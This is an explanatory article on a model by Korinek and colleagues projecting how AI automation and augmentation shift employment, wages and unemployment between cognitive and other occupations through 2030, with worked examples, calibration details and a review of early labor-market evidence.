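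## How many jobs leave cognitive occupations

Cognitive workers as a group lose income partly through lower pay and partly through lost jobs. To count the lost jobs, Korinek and colleagues first calculate target employment, which is what employment would be if people could change groups freely and everyone earned the same wage. Actual employment moves toward the target with a delay.

### An example with 1,000 workers

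This example uses 1,000 workers, 624 in cognitive occupations and 376 in all others. In the substantial scenario, people use AI for 12 percent of labor task instances in 2030, work that used to occupy 120 of the 1,000.

AI automates three quarters of this work, the share that 90 people used to do. New tasks occupy 22.5 people, so automation releases a net 67.5. The other 30 people now work with AI's help. An assisted lawyer needs 36 percent less time for a contract review, but clients order about 25 percent more reviews at the lower price, so the hours lawyers spend on them fall by only 20 percent. That releases another 6 people, for a total of 73.5.

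In the target allocation, all 1,000 people still work. AI doesn't change how people do the remaining tasks, so demand for labor on each of them grows by the same percentage. Work that used to need 926.5 people now employs 1,000, an increase of 7.9 percent. Other occupations therefore grow from 376 workers to about 406, and cognitive occupations shrink from 624 to about 594, a fall of 4.8 percent. Of the roughly 74 people displaced, only about 30 leave cognitive occupations, and the rest move to different cognitive tasks.

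In general, target employment in all other occupations equals employment before AI divided by 1 − D, where

D = m × d × [ψ × (1 − ρ) + (1 − ψ) × (1 − e^(−(1−σ) × a))]

is the share of labor that AI releases. The elasticity of capital supply does not appear in D, so it affects the wage but not target employment in either group.

### Why cognitive employment falls by less than GDP rises

Korinek and colleagues reach the same target from output and the wage. For all other occupations, the log change in target employment is

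Δ ln(Y/L) − σ × Δ ln w.

An electrician gets no direct help from AI in the model, so the cost of electrical work depends only on the wage. Demand for this work rises as the economy gets richer. Anthropic gives the example of faster design and permitting, which could lead to more construction projects. A higher wage makes the work more expensive, and with σ at 0.5, each 1 percent increase in the wage reduces demand by half a percent. In the substantial scenario, leaving out new ideas, the result is 0.085 − 0.5 × 0.017 = 0.0765, the same rise of 7.9 percent.

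In the model, AI does not change the size of the labor force, so every worker the other occupations gain comes from the cognitive group. That group is larger, so the same number of people is a smaller percentage of it. Multiplying the other occupations' 7.9 percent gain by 376/624, or about 0.6, gives a 4.8 percent fall in cognitive employment. This is a little over half the percentage rise in GDP, which would be 8.9 percent higher with everyone employed.

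The paper's explanation of this result covers the case in which AI raises the wage, but the result also holds in some cases where the wage falls. In the extreme scenario with a capital supply elasticity of 1, the wage falls, the cognitive target falls 23 percent, and output per worker rises 29 percent. These figures, like the others in the example, follow from the paper's equations but do not appear in the paper.

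The size of the fall in cognitive employment depends on the assumption that the labor force is fixed. If 1 percent of workers responded to AI by retiring early or going back to school, both employment targets would be 1 percent lower. Cognitive employment would then fall by 5.7 percent instead of 4.8, and employment in the other occupations would rise by 6.9 percent instead of 7.9.

### Automation and augmentation both remove cognitive jobs

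For small changes, the rise in the target for all other occupations is approximately

(1 − ρ) × ψ × m × d + (1 − σ) × (1 − ψ) × m × d × a.

The first term is net displacement, which is the tasks that capital takes over minus the new human tasks. The second is the labor that augmentation releases. In the substantial scenario the terms are 0.0675 and 0.00675, and the approximation gives a 4.5 percent fall in the cognitive target, compared with an exact fall of 4.8 percent. The approximation is much worse in the extreme scenario, where it gives 17 percent and the exact figure is 23 percent.

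The next table shows the exact results. Only its last row comes directly from the paper.

| Percent | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor released by automation, net of new tasks | 1.0 | 6.75 | 27.0 |
| Labor released by augmentation | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Target for all other occupations, change since 2024 | +1.3 | +7.9 | +38.9 |
| Target for cognitive occupations, change since 2024 | −0.8 | −4.8 | −23.4 |
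| Target for cognitive occupations, change since mid-2026 | −0.5 | −4.3 | −22.8 |
| Cognitive employment, change since mid-2026 | −0.5 | −3.9 | −21.5 |

Augmentation removes jobs because making a task cheaper doesn't increase demand for it enough to offset the labor saved each time it is done. In the substantial scenario, the cognitive target would fall by 1.5 percent even if AI assisted workers but automated nothing. With an elasticity of substitution of 1.5, the same assistance would raise the target by 1.8 percent because workers would spend more time on the tasks they do with AI. Lawyers, for example, would spend 25 percent more hours on AI-assisted reviews.

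The direction of the employment change is therefore an assumption of the model. With σ at 0.5, no setting of the five AI numbers makes the cognitive target grow. Even if each automated task led to one new human task, the highest ratio the model allows, the target in the substantial scenario would fall by 0.4 percent.

### From 4.8 percent to 3.9 percent

The paper reports that cognitive employment in the substantial scenario falls 3.9 percent, nearly a percentage point less than the target. About half of the difference arises because the target measures the change since 2024, while the reported figure starts in mid-2026, when AI had already lowered cognitive employment by 0.5 percent. The rest arises because some workers have not yet found jobs in other occupations, and the cognitive wage is about 2 percent below the common wage that defines the target. Firms therefore keep more cognitive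 workers than they would at the common wage.

In the explorer, the share of all workers in cognitive occupations falls from 62.2 percent in 2026 to 59.7 percent in 2030. Of that 2.5 percentage point drop, 1.8 points are workers who have moved to other occupations by 2030 and 0.7 points are workers who still need to.

These figures are relative to a labor force that grows 0.33 percent a year, or 1.2 percent between mid-2026 and the start of 2030. The actual number of cognitive jobs therefore falls by only about 2.8 percent in the substantial scenario and rises by about 0.7 percent in the modest one. A rise in cognitive jobs over the next few years would not by itself contradict the model.

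### The dispute over whether exposed occupations shrink

Some of the economists who commented on the draft questioned whether exposed occupations will shrink and thought they might grow. The usual argument for growth is that lower costs can increase demand. For example, if AI makes software much cheaper to write and companies respond by ordering far more of it, employment of programmers could rise. The model rules this out by giving every task the same low elasticity.

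A higher elasticity alone would not reverse the result for cognitive occupations as a whole. With σ at 1.5 and the substantial scenario's other inputs, the cognitive target still falls by 3.8 percent, because most AI use in that scenario replaces workers. The target would grow only if the automation share were below about a quarter. The critics are therefore right only if there is much less automation than the scenarios assume or there are many more new tasks. Their case is stronger for particular occupations, where demand may be very elastic and AI may mostly assist workers.

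A second objection is that the tasks in a job differ in the skill they require. Korinek and colleagues cite Autor and Thompson (2025), who find that automating an occupation's inexpert tasks raises the wage for the remaining work and the expertise it requires, while automating expert tasks lowers both. They also cite a 2026 paper by Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson, in which technology that standardizes tasks lowers wages without lowering employment. If AI took over the hardest part of tax preparation, for example, tax preparers might earn less, but more people could do the job. The model has one type of worker and one wage for each group, so it cannot represent these effects. It may overstate job losses in occupations that become easier to enter, and it leaves out pay cuts within them.

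### Employment in exposed jobs so far

The most detailed US evidence comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed set of firms that use the payroll company ADP and together employ 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month from January 2021 to June 2026. The study sorts occupations into fifths using the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, which are also the basis for the model's 2030 values for affected mass.

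Employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, compared with about 6 percent for all workers in the sample. The sample includes only firms that survived the whole period, which probably makes both growth rates higher than in the economy as a whole.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. It comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, rather than from more young people losing or leaving their jobs. Older workers show no comparable gap.

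Brynjolfsson and his coauthors also separate occupations by how people use Claude in them. Employment of young workers declined where Claude mostly automates tasks and was flat or rising where it mostly complements workers. This is consistent with the model's prediction that augmentation removes jobs too, because the predicted effect is still far too small to see. If all AI use in mid-2026 were augmentation, it would release only about 0.2 percent of labor at the substantial scenario's starting gain.

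The study does not establish that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and his coauthors control for education, and exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging somewhat before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, a discrepancy concentrated in education, health care and public administration, according to their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). Iscenko and Millet (2026) rejected AI as the explanation for the 2025 version of the results, which put the relative decline at 16 percent. In reply to such doubts, Brynjolfsson and his coauthors point out that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

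Canadian evidence is weaker still. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) finds that employment generally grew from November 2022 to December 2025, regardless of exposure to AI. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports that a later study by the agency found little evidence that AI is to blame for weaker hiring of young people. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). However, the Bank of Canada finds that the risk of unemployment in highly exposed occupations has risen since 2019. As in the American data, the risk rose because people have more trouble getting hired, while they lose or leave jobs at about the same rate as elsewhere.

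The Banque de France found in "Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people" (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total headcount shows no discernible fall. In a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms in early 2026, firms predicted that AI would have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years (Genre and Parpais). The French Treasury concludes in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) that studies cannot yet determine the total effect, because too little time has passed and firms still use AI only modestly.

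None of this settles whether exposed occupations will shrink. The model's equations imply that by mid-2026 AI had lowered the cognitive target by 0.3 to 0.8 percent, depending on the scenario. A change that small is hard to distinguish from other influences on employment, so the absence of widespread job losses is consistent with all three scenarios.

The evidence on young workers is more informative about how the adjustment happens. In the model, new entrants to the labor force join the two groups in proportion to their sizes, so young people keep entering cognitive occupations at the usual rate even as employers there need fewer workers. The hiring data suggest that employers cut back on entrants first. If more young people started out in other occupations, fewer experienced workers would have to change occupation for cognitive employment to reach its target. Young people would then bear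 more of the burden, which the model cannot show because it does not distinguish workers by age.

### Nurses and the limits of two groups

Korinek and colleagues count twelve of the 22 civilian major groups of US occupations as cognitive. Registered nurses are in one of the twelve (group 29), but nurses' aides are not. A coder who became a registered nurse would therefore still be in a cognitive occupation, contrary to the explorer's suggestion that displaced coders could escape into nursing. The same error appears in the paper, which illustrates the difficulty of changing groups with the example that a software engineer cannot immediately become an electrician or a nurse.

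Software engineers and nurses are both in the model's cognitive group, so growing demand for nurses would count as growth in cognitive employment. Workers can move between tasks within a group immediately, so a software engineer can become a nurse without taking time to get a degree or license. But a shop assistant who takes a job in a restaurant kitchen has to change groups, which is difficult in the model.

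The cognitive group is very broad, so moving nurses to the other group would fix only that example. Programmers, for example, are more than three times as exposed as the group's average. Of the 73.5 people per thousand whom AI releases in the substantial scenario, about 44 stay in the group. The model assumes that they change jobs without difficulty, but some of them would face a move as hard as any between the two groups.

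If the same AI use were concentrated in occupations with 30 percent of workers instead of 62.4 percent, GDP would rise by the same amount and AI would release the same 73.5 people. But about 56 of them would have to leave those occupations, instead of 30. Employment there would fall by 18.5 percent, about twice the percentage gain in GDP. The finding that cognitive employment falls by less than GDP rises therefore depends on defining cognitive occupations so broadly that they include most American workers.

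## Slow wages, job search and unemployment

In the model, unemployment arises while employment moves toward its target. Korinek and colleagues work through two causes, slow wage adjustment and slow job search, month by month.

### One month in the model

This example uses invented numbers and the extreme scenario's settings for job search. In normal times, a labor force of 10,000 has 6,000 people in cognitive jobs, 3,616 in other jobs and 384 unemployed. Of the unemployed, 176 last worked in cognitive occupations and 208 in others. AI then changes demand so that, at last month's pay, firms want 100 fewer cognitive workers and 100 more workers in other occupations. This 1.7 percent monthly fall in demand for cognitive workers is close to the pace that the extreme scenario reaches at the end of 2029.

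The cognitive wage responds first. Its clearing level is the wage at which firms would employ everyone attached to cognitive occupations, meaning current employees plus any unemployed former employees beyond the normal number. The actual wage moves only part of the way:

w_C / w = (last month's w_C / w)^ξm × (w_clear / w)^(1 − ξm), with ξm = ξ^(1/12)

Here w_C is the cognitive wage, w_clear is its clearing level, and w is the common wage everyone would earn if people could change groups freely. Wage rigidity, ξ, is 0.5 in all three scenarios, so ξm is 0.944. The wage therefore closes 5.6 percent of the gap each month and half of it in a year. In the example, this month's small pay cut saves about 6 of the 100 jobs and leaves a surplus of 94 workers.

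Firms reduce the surplus through quits before they lay anyone off. Each month, 0.63 percent of cognitive workers, or 38 people, leave their jobs for ordinary reasons. The model calls all of these departures quits. Firms with a surplus do not replace them, and they lay off whoever is still surplus:

layoffs = max(0, surplus − quits) = 94 − 38 = 56

Since firms replace none of the 38, they advertise no cognitive jobs this month.

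Other occupations advertise jobs to replace their own quits, which are 1.40 percent of employment or 51 people, and to fill a fraction θ of their shortfall. They expect to fill only 64 percent of openings within a month, so they advertise more jobs than they need:

openings = (quits + θ × shortfall) / 0.64 = (51 + 0.50 × 100) / 0.64 ≈ 158

The posting speed, θ, is 0.10 in the modest scenario, 0.25 in the substantial one and 0.50 in the extreme one.

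Unemployed people look for work in both groups, but their search outside the old group is only a fraction μ as effective. This search discount is 0.17, 0.08 and 0.04, going from the modest scenario to the extreme one. In the example, the 176 former cognitive workers count as only 7 searchers for other jobs. Together with the 208 people who come from those occupations, that makes 215 effective searchers. A matching function turns searchers and openings into hires:

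hires = χ × S × v / (S^ι + v^ι)^(1/ι)

S is effective search, v is the number of openings, χ is 0.76 and ι is 1.27. When either searchers or openings far outnumber the other, hires approach 76 percent of the smaller number. With 215 searchers and 158 openings, employers hire about 80 people, and only 3 of them are former cognitive workers.

| People, out of 10,000 | Start of month | End of month |
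|---|---|---|
| Employed in cognitive occupations | 6,000 | 5,906 |
| Employed in all other occupations | 3,616 | 3,645 |
| Unemployed, from cognitive occupations | 176 | 267 |
| Unemployed, from all other occupations | 208 | 182 |

The unemployment rate rises from 3.8 to 4.5 percent in one month. The next month starts from the new totals, and fewer people quit. In the model, 55 percent of normal quits depend on how easily people find new jobs. A former cognitive worker's monthly chance of finding a job has dropped from 21.5 to 1.5 percent, so only 18 cognitive workers quit instead of 38. Firms would now have to lay off more people to shrink by the same amount.

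### Calibration to the US labor market

The starting values come mostly from the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey behind US unemployment statistics. The survey's 2025 averages give an unemployment rate of 3.8 percent, lower than the official rates of 4.0 percent in January 2025 and 4.3 percent a year later (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). The paper uses tables of unemployment by occupation, which probably omit people who have never had a job. Changes in the model's unemployment rate are therefore easier to compare with official statistics than its level.

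Korinek and colleagues estimate movements between jobs and unemployment from CPS data for 2010 to 2019. In an average month, 22 percent of unemployed people found a job, while 0.84 percent of cognitive workers and 1.84 percent of other workers became unemployed. These rates imply more unemployment than there was in 2025, so the researchers keep only the ratio between the two groups' rates of entering unemployment, and lower both until inflows and outflows balance at 3.8 percent unemployment. The resulting quit rates are 0.63 percent a month for cognitive workers and 1.40 percent for others, and their normal unemployment rates are 2.9 and 5.4 percent.

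The adjustment affects layoffs. At the measured rate of 0.84 percent, unfilled quits could absorb a third more of any surplus.

The search discount is based on the occupations in which unemployed people found work. Excluding apparent switches that were only coding errors, one in seven job-finders switched between cognitive and other occupations. Among job-finders from cognitive occupations, 19 percent took a non-cognitive job, so their odds of switching were 19/81, or 0.235. Among those from other occupations, 11 percent took a cognitive job, so their odds were 11/89, or 0.124.

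In the model, a cognitive worker's odds of crossing equal μ times the hiring rate in other occupations divided by the hiring rate in cognitive ones. For people crossing in the opposite direction, the ratio of hiring rates is upside down. Multiplying the two odds cancels the hiring rates and leaves μ²:

μ = √(0.235 × 0.124) = 0.17

Searching outside a worker's old group is about a sixth as effective as searching inside it. This estimate attributes every failure to switch groups to the difficulty of switching, but some people would rather wait for a job in their own field, and a larger pay difference could change their minds.

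### When layoffs begin

At the normal quit rate, firms can shrink cognitive employment by about 7 percent a year without laying anyone off. Even if nobody could find a new job, some workers would still quit for other reasons, which would let firms shrink it by 0.28 percent a month, or about 3 percent a year. The table compares these rates with the pace of each scenario. The last two rows are not in the paper but follow from the paper's equations.

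| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search discount (μ) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Posting speed (θ), per month | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Monthly fall in the cognitive target at the end of 2029, percent | 0.02 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Highest possible monthly chance of crossing to another occupation, percent | 13 | 6 | 3 |

In the substantial scenario, the target never falls fast enough to cause layoffs. Cognitive unemployment rises from 2.9 to 4.5 percent entirely because firms hire fewer people, so anyone who leaves a job has more trouble finding another. The decline in the payroll evidence on young workers also came from weaker hiring.

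In the extreme scenario, layoffs begin around the start of 2028. By then, the target is falling by 0.3 to 0.4 percent a month, and quits have dropped to a similar rate because cognitive jobs are hard to find. The gap widens quickly over the next two years.

While layoffs continue, cognitive occupations have no openings, so a displaced cognitive worker can only find a job outside them. The matching function limits the monthly chance of finding one to μ × 0.76. When μ is 0.04, that limit is about 3 percent, which implies an average wait of nearly three years. At least 69 percent of these workers would still be jobless after one year and at least 33 percent after three.

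Taken literally, the extreme scenario implies that no American school would hire a teacher, and no hospital a registered nurse, for about two years. This is because both occupations are in the cognitive group, and the model treats all employers in a group as one. In reality, some would hire while others cut jobs. If total cognitive employment stayed the same, each additional hire would mean one more layoff or unfilled quit elsewhere. The unemployment rate would not change, but more people would spend time unemployed, each for a shorter period, so the three-year wait is less credible than the unemployment rate.

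Descriptions of the extreme scenario can also make its layoffs sound larger than they are. Michigan Public reports that nearly 14 percent of workers lose their jobs to AI and that fewer than half of them find new ones. *程序员转行电工*, a Chinese news report by 葛 (2026), gives the explorer's exact figures. By 2030, 13.5 percent of all workers are displaced, made up of 5.2 percent who have moved to other occupations and 8.3 percent who still need to. But the 13.5 percent is the fall in the share of workers with cognitive jobs, and part of that fall comes from firms not replacing workers who leave. By a rough calculation from the paper's equations, layoffs account for about half of it.

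### Why pay in the two groups diverges

Each group has its own wage while workers are moving, and the two wages can end up far apart.

| Gap from the no-AI path in 2030, percent | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive wage | 0.4 | −0.3 | −11.5 |
| Wage in all other occupations | 1.1 | 5.9 | 33.6 |

The wage in other occupations has no rigidity. It rises until employers want only as many workers as they can get. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the wage rises by twice the amount by which output growth exceeds employment growth:

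Δ ln w_N = (Δ ln Y − Δ ln ℓ_N) / 0.5

where w_N and ℓ_N are the wage and employment in other occupations. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 0.281 above its no-AI path in logs, while employment in other occupations is only about 0.134 above its starting share of the labor force. The formula then gives a wage gain of 0.294, or 34 percent, close to the paper's figure. If workers could move freely, employment in these occupations would rise by 39 percent instead of 14, and most of the pay increase would disappear.

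Electricians' wages therefore rise in this scenario largely because office workers have trouble becoming electricians, which also keeps office workers unemployed. A policy that made retraining easier would help displaced workers but slow wage growth for people already in the growing occupations.

### Lower wages or more unemployment

Wage rigidity affects how much of the loss takes the form of unemployment. Korinek and colleagues rerun two scenarios with other values of ξ. The wage and GDP figures below are percentage gaps from the no-AI path in 2030, and the employment figures are percentage changes since mid-2026.

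| Scenario and ξ | GDP | Average wage | Cognitive wage | Other wage | Cognitive employment | Cognitive unemployment, percent | Total unemployment, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial, 0.5 | 8.3 | 2.1 | −0.3 | 5.9 | −3.9 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Substantial, 0.75 | 7.9 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 4.5 | −4.6 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Substantial, 0.9 | 7.7 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 3.7 | −5.0 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Extreme, 0 | 36.6 | 1.6 | −42.2 | 70.1 | −1.3 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
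| Extreme, 0.5 | 32.4 | 9.7 | −11.5 | 33.6 | −21.5 | 17.9 | 11.9 |
| Extreme, 0.75 | 30.5 | 11.1 | −2.9 | 25.8 | −25.9 | 21.7 | 13.9 |
| Extreme, 0.9 | 29.2 | 11.9 | 2.8 | 21.1 | −28.5 | 24.0 | 15.2 |

Wage rigidity makes little difference in the substantial scenario, but in the extreme scenario it determines whether AI mainly reduces cognitive workers' pay or their employment. With fully flexible wages, cognitive workers earn 42 percent less than they would without AI, but their unemployment rate is 2.6 percent, slightly below normal. With very rigid wages, those who keep their jobs earn 2.8 percent more than they would without AI, but 24 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed.

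*Five Misunderstandings About AI's Labor Impacts* makes an argument that matches the flexible case: in an efficient labor market, lower demand for human work need not reduce employment, because wages fall until hiring a person is worthwhile for both sides. In the extreme scenario, wages have to fall very far because tasks are complements. At a given level of output, cognitive workers' wages must fall by about 2 percent before firms want 1 percent more of them.

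The flexible case also shows a weakness in how the model treats workers' choices. Other occupations end up paying nearly three times as much as cognitive ones, yet cognitive employment falls by only 1.3 percent. In the model, people do not look for another job while they have one, and whether they quit depends only on their chance of finding a job, not on the pay gap. In reality, many people would leave cognitive work over a pay gap that large, and others would stop working. Cognitive workers would then be scarcer, which would limit the fall in their pay.

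The average wage is a particularly poor guide to the effects of wage rigidity because it leaves out people without jobs. In the extreme scenario, it rises from 1.6 percent above the no-AI path with flexible wages to 11.9 percent above it with very rigid ones. Total labor income, which is the average wage multiplied by employment, falls from about 2 percent above its no-AI path to 1.4 percent below it. Rigid wages also reduce GDP, since unemployed people produce nothing. But they increase total pay in cognitive occupations, because the higher wages of those who keep their jobs outweigh the pay lost by those who don't.

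### Evidence for the rigidity value

A rigidity of 0.5 is a compromise between two kinds of evidence. Employers reset base pay about once a year for people who stay in their jobs, and rarely cut it in dollar terms. If real pay could fall only through inflation, a large gap would take a decade to close, which suggests a rigidity near 0.9. Pay is much more flexible for people who change jobs, since the wages of new hires move almost one for one with productivity.

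Korinek and colleagues choose a lower value than the evidence on job stayers suggests because they expect a large, visible and permanent shock to overcome resistance to pay cuts. They point out that pay cuts became common in 2009 and 2020, and that real wages fell by several percent within two years during the inflation of 2021 to 2023.

The last example is weaker evidence because high inflation let employers reduce real pay without announcing a cut. Still, the extreme scenario requires few cuts to pay in dollars. A cognitive wage 11.5 percent below its no-AI path in 2030 is about 6 percent below its mid-2026 level after inflation. If prices rose 2 percent a year, pay in dollars would be almost unchanged over the three and a half years. Most of the fall comes late, so some employers would probably have to cut pay in 2029, but a long pay freeze would produce much of the fall in real pay. The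 flexible case would require pay in dollars to fall by about a third.

The rigidity applies to the gap between the cognitive wage and the common wage. When AI raises the common wage, cognitive pay rises with it immediately, which is why very rigid wages leave cognitive workers' pay above its no-AI path. If employers were also slow to pass on general productivity gains, cognitive pay would be lower and they would keep more workers.

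### How much the search assumptions matter

The paper has no comparable table for the search discount or the posting speed, although neither has a firm value. The explorer lets visitors vary the search discount, though.

A rough calculation indicates how much μ and θ affect unemployment. It uses the paper's job search equations and holds cognitive employment near its reported path. For the extreme scenario, it gives total unemployment of about 12 percent, close to the paper's 11.9 percent. Raising μ from 0.04 to its historical value of 0.17 lowers total unemployment to roughly 7 percent and cognitive unemployment to roughly 10 percent. Reducing θ from 0.50 to 0.10 raises total unemployment by only about one percentage point.

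The search discount therefore accounts for more than half of the extreme scenario's additional unemployment. The posting speed matters less because advertising more jobs would hardly help when so many are already unfilled. By 2030, other occupations in that scenario have about four openings for each effective searcher and fill only about one in six openings each month.

Korinek and colleagues give two reasons for setting μ below its historical value of 0.17. The first is that cognitive workers differ in how often they leave the cognitive group after unemployment. Among those who find a job, 28 percent of sales and office workers take one outside the group, compared with 10 percent of managers and professionals. Fitting μ to managers and professionals gives about 0.09, close to the substantial scenario's 0.08. But fitting it to sales and office workers gives a value near 0.3, and AI also affects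 much of their work. The historical value already averages over both groups, so 0.08 fits only if AI mainly displaces managers and professionals.

The second reason for lowering μ is that crossing is harder when many people search at once for jobs that do not exist yet. But the model's matching function already lowers each person's chance of a match when many people are searching, and its posting speed already delays new jobs. Lowering μ for the same reason counts the effect twice. It also fits poorly with an extreme scenario in which most openings go unfilled.

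A better argument for a low μ is that people who cross in normal times are probably the ones who find it easiest. Some have done such work before or have transferable skills. If a fifth of cognitive jobs disappeared, people without these advantages would have to cross too. An apprenticeship can also take longer than the scenarios last.

A constant μ is still hard to defend in the extreme scenario. By 2030, pay in other occupations is 51 percent higher than in cognitive ones, and employers in those other occupations cannot find enough staff. These employers would have strong reasons to lower entry requirements and pay for training, and unemployed people to accept jobs they once ruled out. Both responses would raise μ over time. They might come too late to matter before 2030 in licensed work, but they could come quickly in warehouses, kitchens and care homes.

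### People who leave the labor force

Nobody in the model stops looking for work. Between 2023 and 2025, 3.3 million people lost jobs they had held for at least three years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026). In January 2026, 66.1 percent of them were working again, but many of the others were no longer looking. The Bureau's *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026) reports that 17.0 percent of displaced men and 14.3 percent of displaced women had left the labor force.

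Older displaced workers are much more likely than younger ones to leave the labor force. In the previous survey, 52.5 percent of displaced workers aged 65 and over had left, compared with 8.8 percent of those aged 25 to 54 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *65.7 percent of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2024*, 2024).

If one in six of the people who still need to move in the extreme scenario gave up looking, total unemployment would be about 10.7 percent instead of 11.9. The share who give up could well be higher, because few people would keep searching for three years. Official unemployment could therefore be considerably lower than the model projects even if no more people had jobs. Employment as a share of the whole adult population would be a safer measure.

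Judging by the same data, the model seems to overstate how quickly displaced workers find jobs in normal times. In the model, former cognitive workers normally have a 21.5 percent chance of finding a job each month. At that rate, if firms had displaced people at a steady pace over three years, about 90 percent would be back at work by the survey date. In fact, 66 percent were, or roughly 79 percent of those still in the labor force. The model's rate comes from all unemployed people, many of whom are between jobs only briefly, whereas people who lose a long-held job tend to search for longer. At the extreme scenario's highest possible rate of about 3 percent a month, the same calculation puts 41 percent back at work.

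### Retirement and new entrants

Occupations can also shrink without anyone changing jobs. Tabarrok notes that a retiring accountant does not need to retrain, and that a young person can choose a growing occupation from the start. He argues that the paper makes too little allowance for retirements and new entrants, although he concedes that they have little effect by 2030.

He seems to concede too much for the substantial scenario, judging by the paper's own numbers. The paper's normal quit rate for the whole economy is 11 percent a year, of which 5 points are people leaving the labor force. If cognitive workers left the labor force at that 5 percent rate and nobody replaced them, cognitive employment would fall by about 16 percent between mid-2026 and the start of 2030. The substantial scenario's target for cognitive employment falls by 4.3 percent. Employment would fall that far if about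 a quarter of the people who would normally replace those leavers started out in other occupations instead. Nobody would have to move between groups, and unemployment might barely rise.

The model rules this out by sending everyone who quits, including those who represent retirees, into the pool of unemployed job seekers. In effect, the young person who replaces a retiring accountant starts as an unemployed accountant and faces the same search discount. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that entry and exit have historically accounted for much of the shift in employment between occupations. They chose to study the case in which displaced workers must pass through unemployment.

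The 16 percent is an upper limit. Some people who leave the labor force come back a year or two later and expect to return to their old field. Students already training for cognitive jobs cannot easily switch fields before 2030, and they may not notice a decline of about 1 percent a year. But the payroll data on young workers suggest that employers are already cutting back on entrants first, so this channel probably matters more than it does in the model.

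Retirement and entry could still reduce unemployment in the extreme scenario, but not nearly as much. The cognitive target falls by almost 14 percent in 2029 alone, nearly three times the annual rate at which people leave the labor force, so most of the adjustment would fall on people in the middle of their careers.

### What people earn after they move

In the model, a cognitive worker who finds a job in another occupation immediately earns the full wage there. In the extreme scenario, this is a raise of about 51 percent over the cognitive wage. In the studies that Korinek and colleagues cite, however, displaced workers who find new jobs typically earn 10 to 20 percent less than before, and the losses are concentrated among people who change occupation. These workers lose the value of their seniority and of skills specific to their old occupation, and their earnings can stay lower for years.

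If movers started 10 to 20 percent below the wage of their new group, then in the substantial scenario, where that wage is 5.9 percent above its no-AI path, they would earn 5 to 15 percent less than they would have without AI. In the model they earn more. In the extreme scenario they would still earn 7 to 20 percent more than without AI, but only because everyone in the model starts on the same wage. A software engineer who earned twice as much as an electrician before AI would take a large pay cut by becoming one, even after the electrician's pay had risen by a third.

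The effect on the totals is smaller. In the extreme scenario, about 6 percent of the people working in 2030 have moved out of cognitive occupations. If they earned 15 percent less than the model assumes because they were less productive in their new jobs, total labor income would be about 1 percent lower, enough to turn the scenario's 0.5 percent gain into a loss.

Reviewers of the draft raised a related criticism, which Anthropic lists as unresolved. The model does not follow individual workers, so it only roughly captures how much displacement harms them. In the model, someone unemployed for two years is as likely to find a job as someone who lost one last month. In practice, long unemployment tends to make a person harder to hire. This omission would matter little in the substantial scenario, where cognitive workers can still find jobs in their own group, but much more in the extreme one,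 where many would be out of work for over a year.

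## AI's effect on research and new ideas

Besides making existing work cheaper, AI can help people discover new products and methods, which add to the model's stock of ideas. Korinek and colleagues call the effect of these discoveries surprisingly small. Even in the extreme scenario, they raise labor productivity by less than 1 percent by 2030.

### Why ideas get harder to find

The model uses semi-endogenous growth theory, which Jones helped develop in the 1990s. In this theory, research produces growth, but each discovery makes the next one harder. If a country doubles its research budget once, it grows faster for a time before returning to its normal growth rate, and its level of technology stays permanently higher. To keep growing, it has to keep increasing its research.

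The growth rate of the ideas stock, A, is

g_A = ν × R^λ / A^(1−φ)

where R is research spending and ν is a constant. The paper sets λ to 1, so twice as much research yields twice as many new ideas, with no duplicated effort. The exponent 1 − φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At the paper's value of 2.86, once the ideas stock has doubled, keeping it growing at the same rate takes 7.3 times as much research (2^2.86).

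That value comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. Their estimate is 3.1, but it measures ideas by their effect on TFP and research by the number of skilled workers that research spending could hire. In the model, ideas improve only labor, which earns 60 percent of income, so a 1 percent larger ideas stock raises TFP by 0.6 percent. Multiplying 3.1 by 0.6 gives 1.86. Wages also rise with the ideas stock, so a given budget hires fewer researchers over time, which adds 1 and brings the total to 2.86.

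Without AI, the stock of ideas grows 1.67 percent a year, which requires research spending to grow 4.8 percent a year (2.86 × 1.67). GDP grows only 2 percent a year, so research spending has to rise from 3.5 percent of GDP in 2024 to 4.1 percent in 2030. The model assumes the same rising share with or without AI.

### How AI adds to research

Because research spending is the same share of GDP with or without AI, AI raises it by the same percentage as GDP. In the extreme scenario, that increase is 32 percent in 2030 (0.28 in logs). At the GDP levels in the scenario explorer, this adds about $450 billion a year to research spending.

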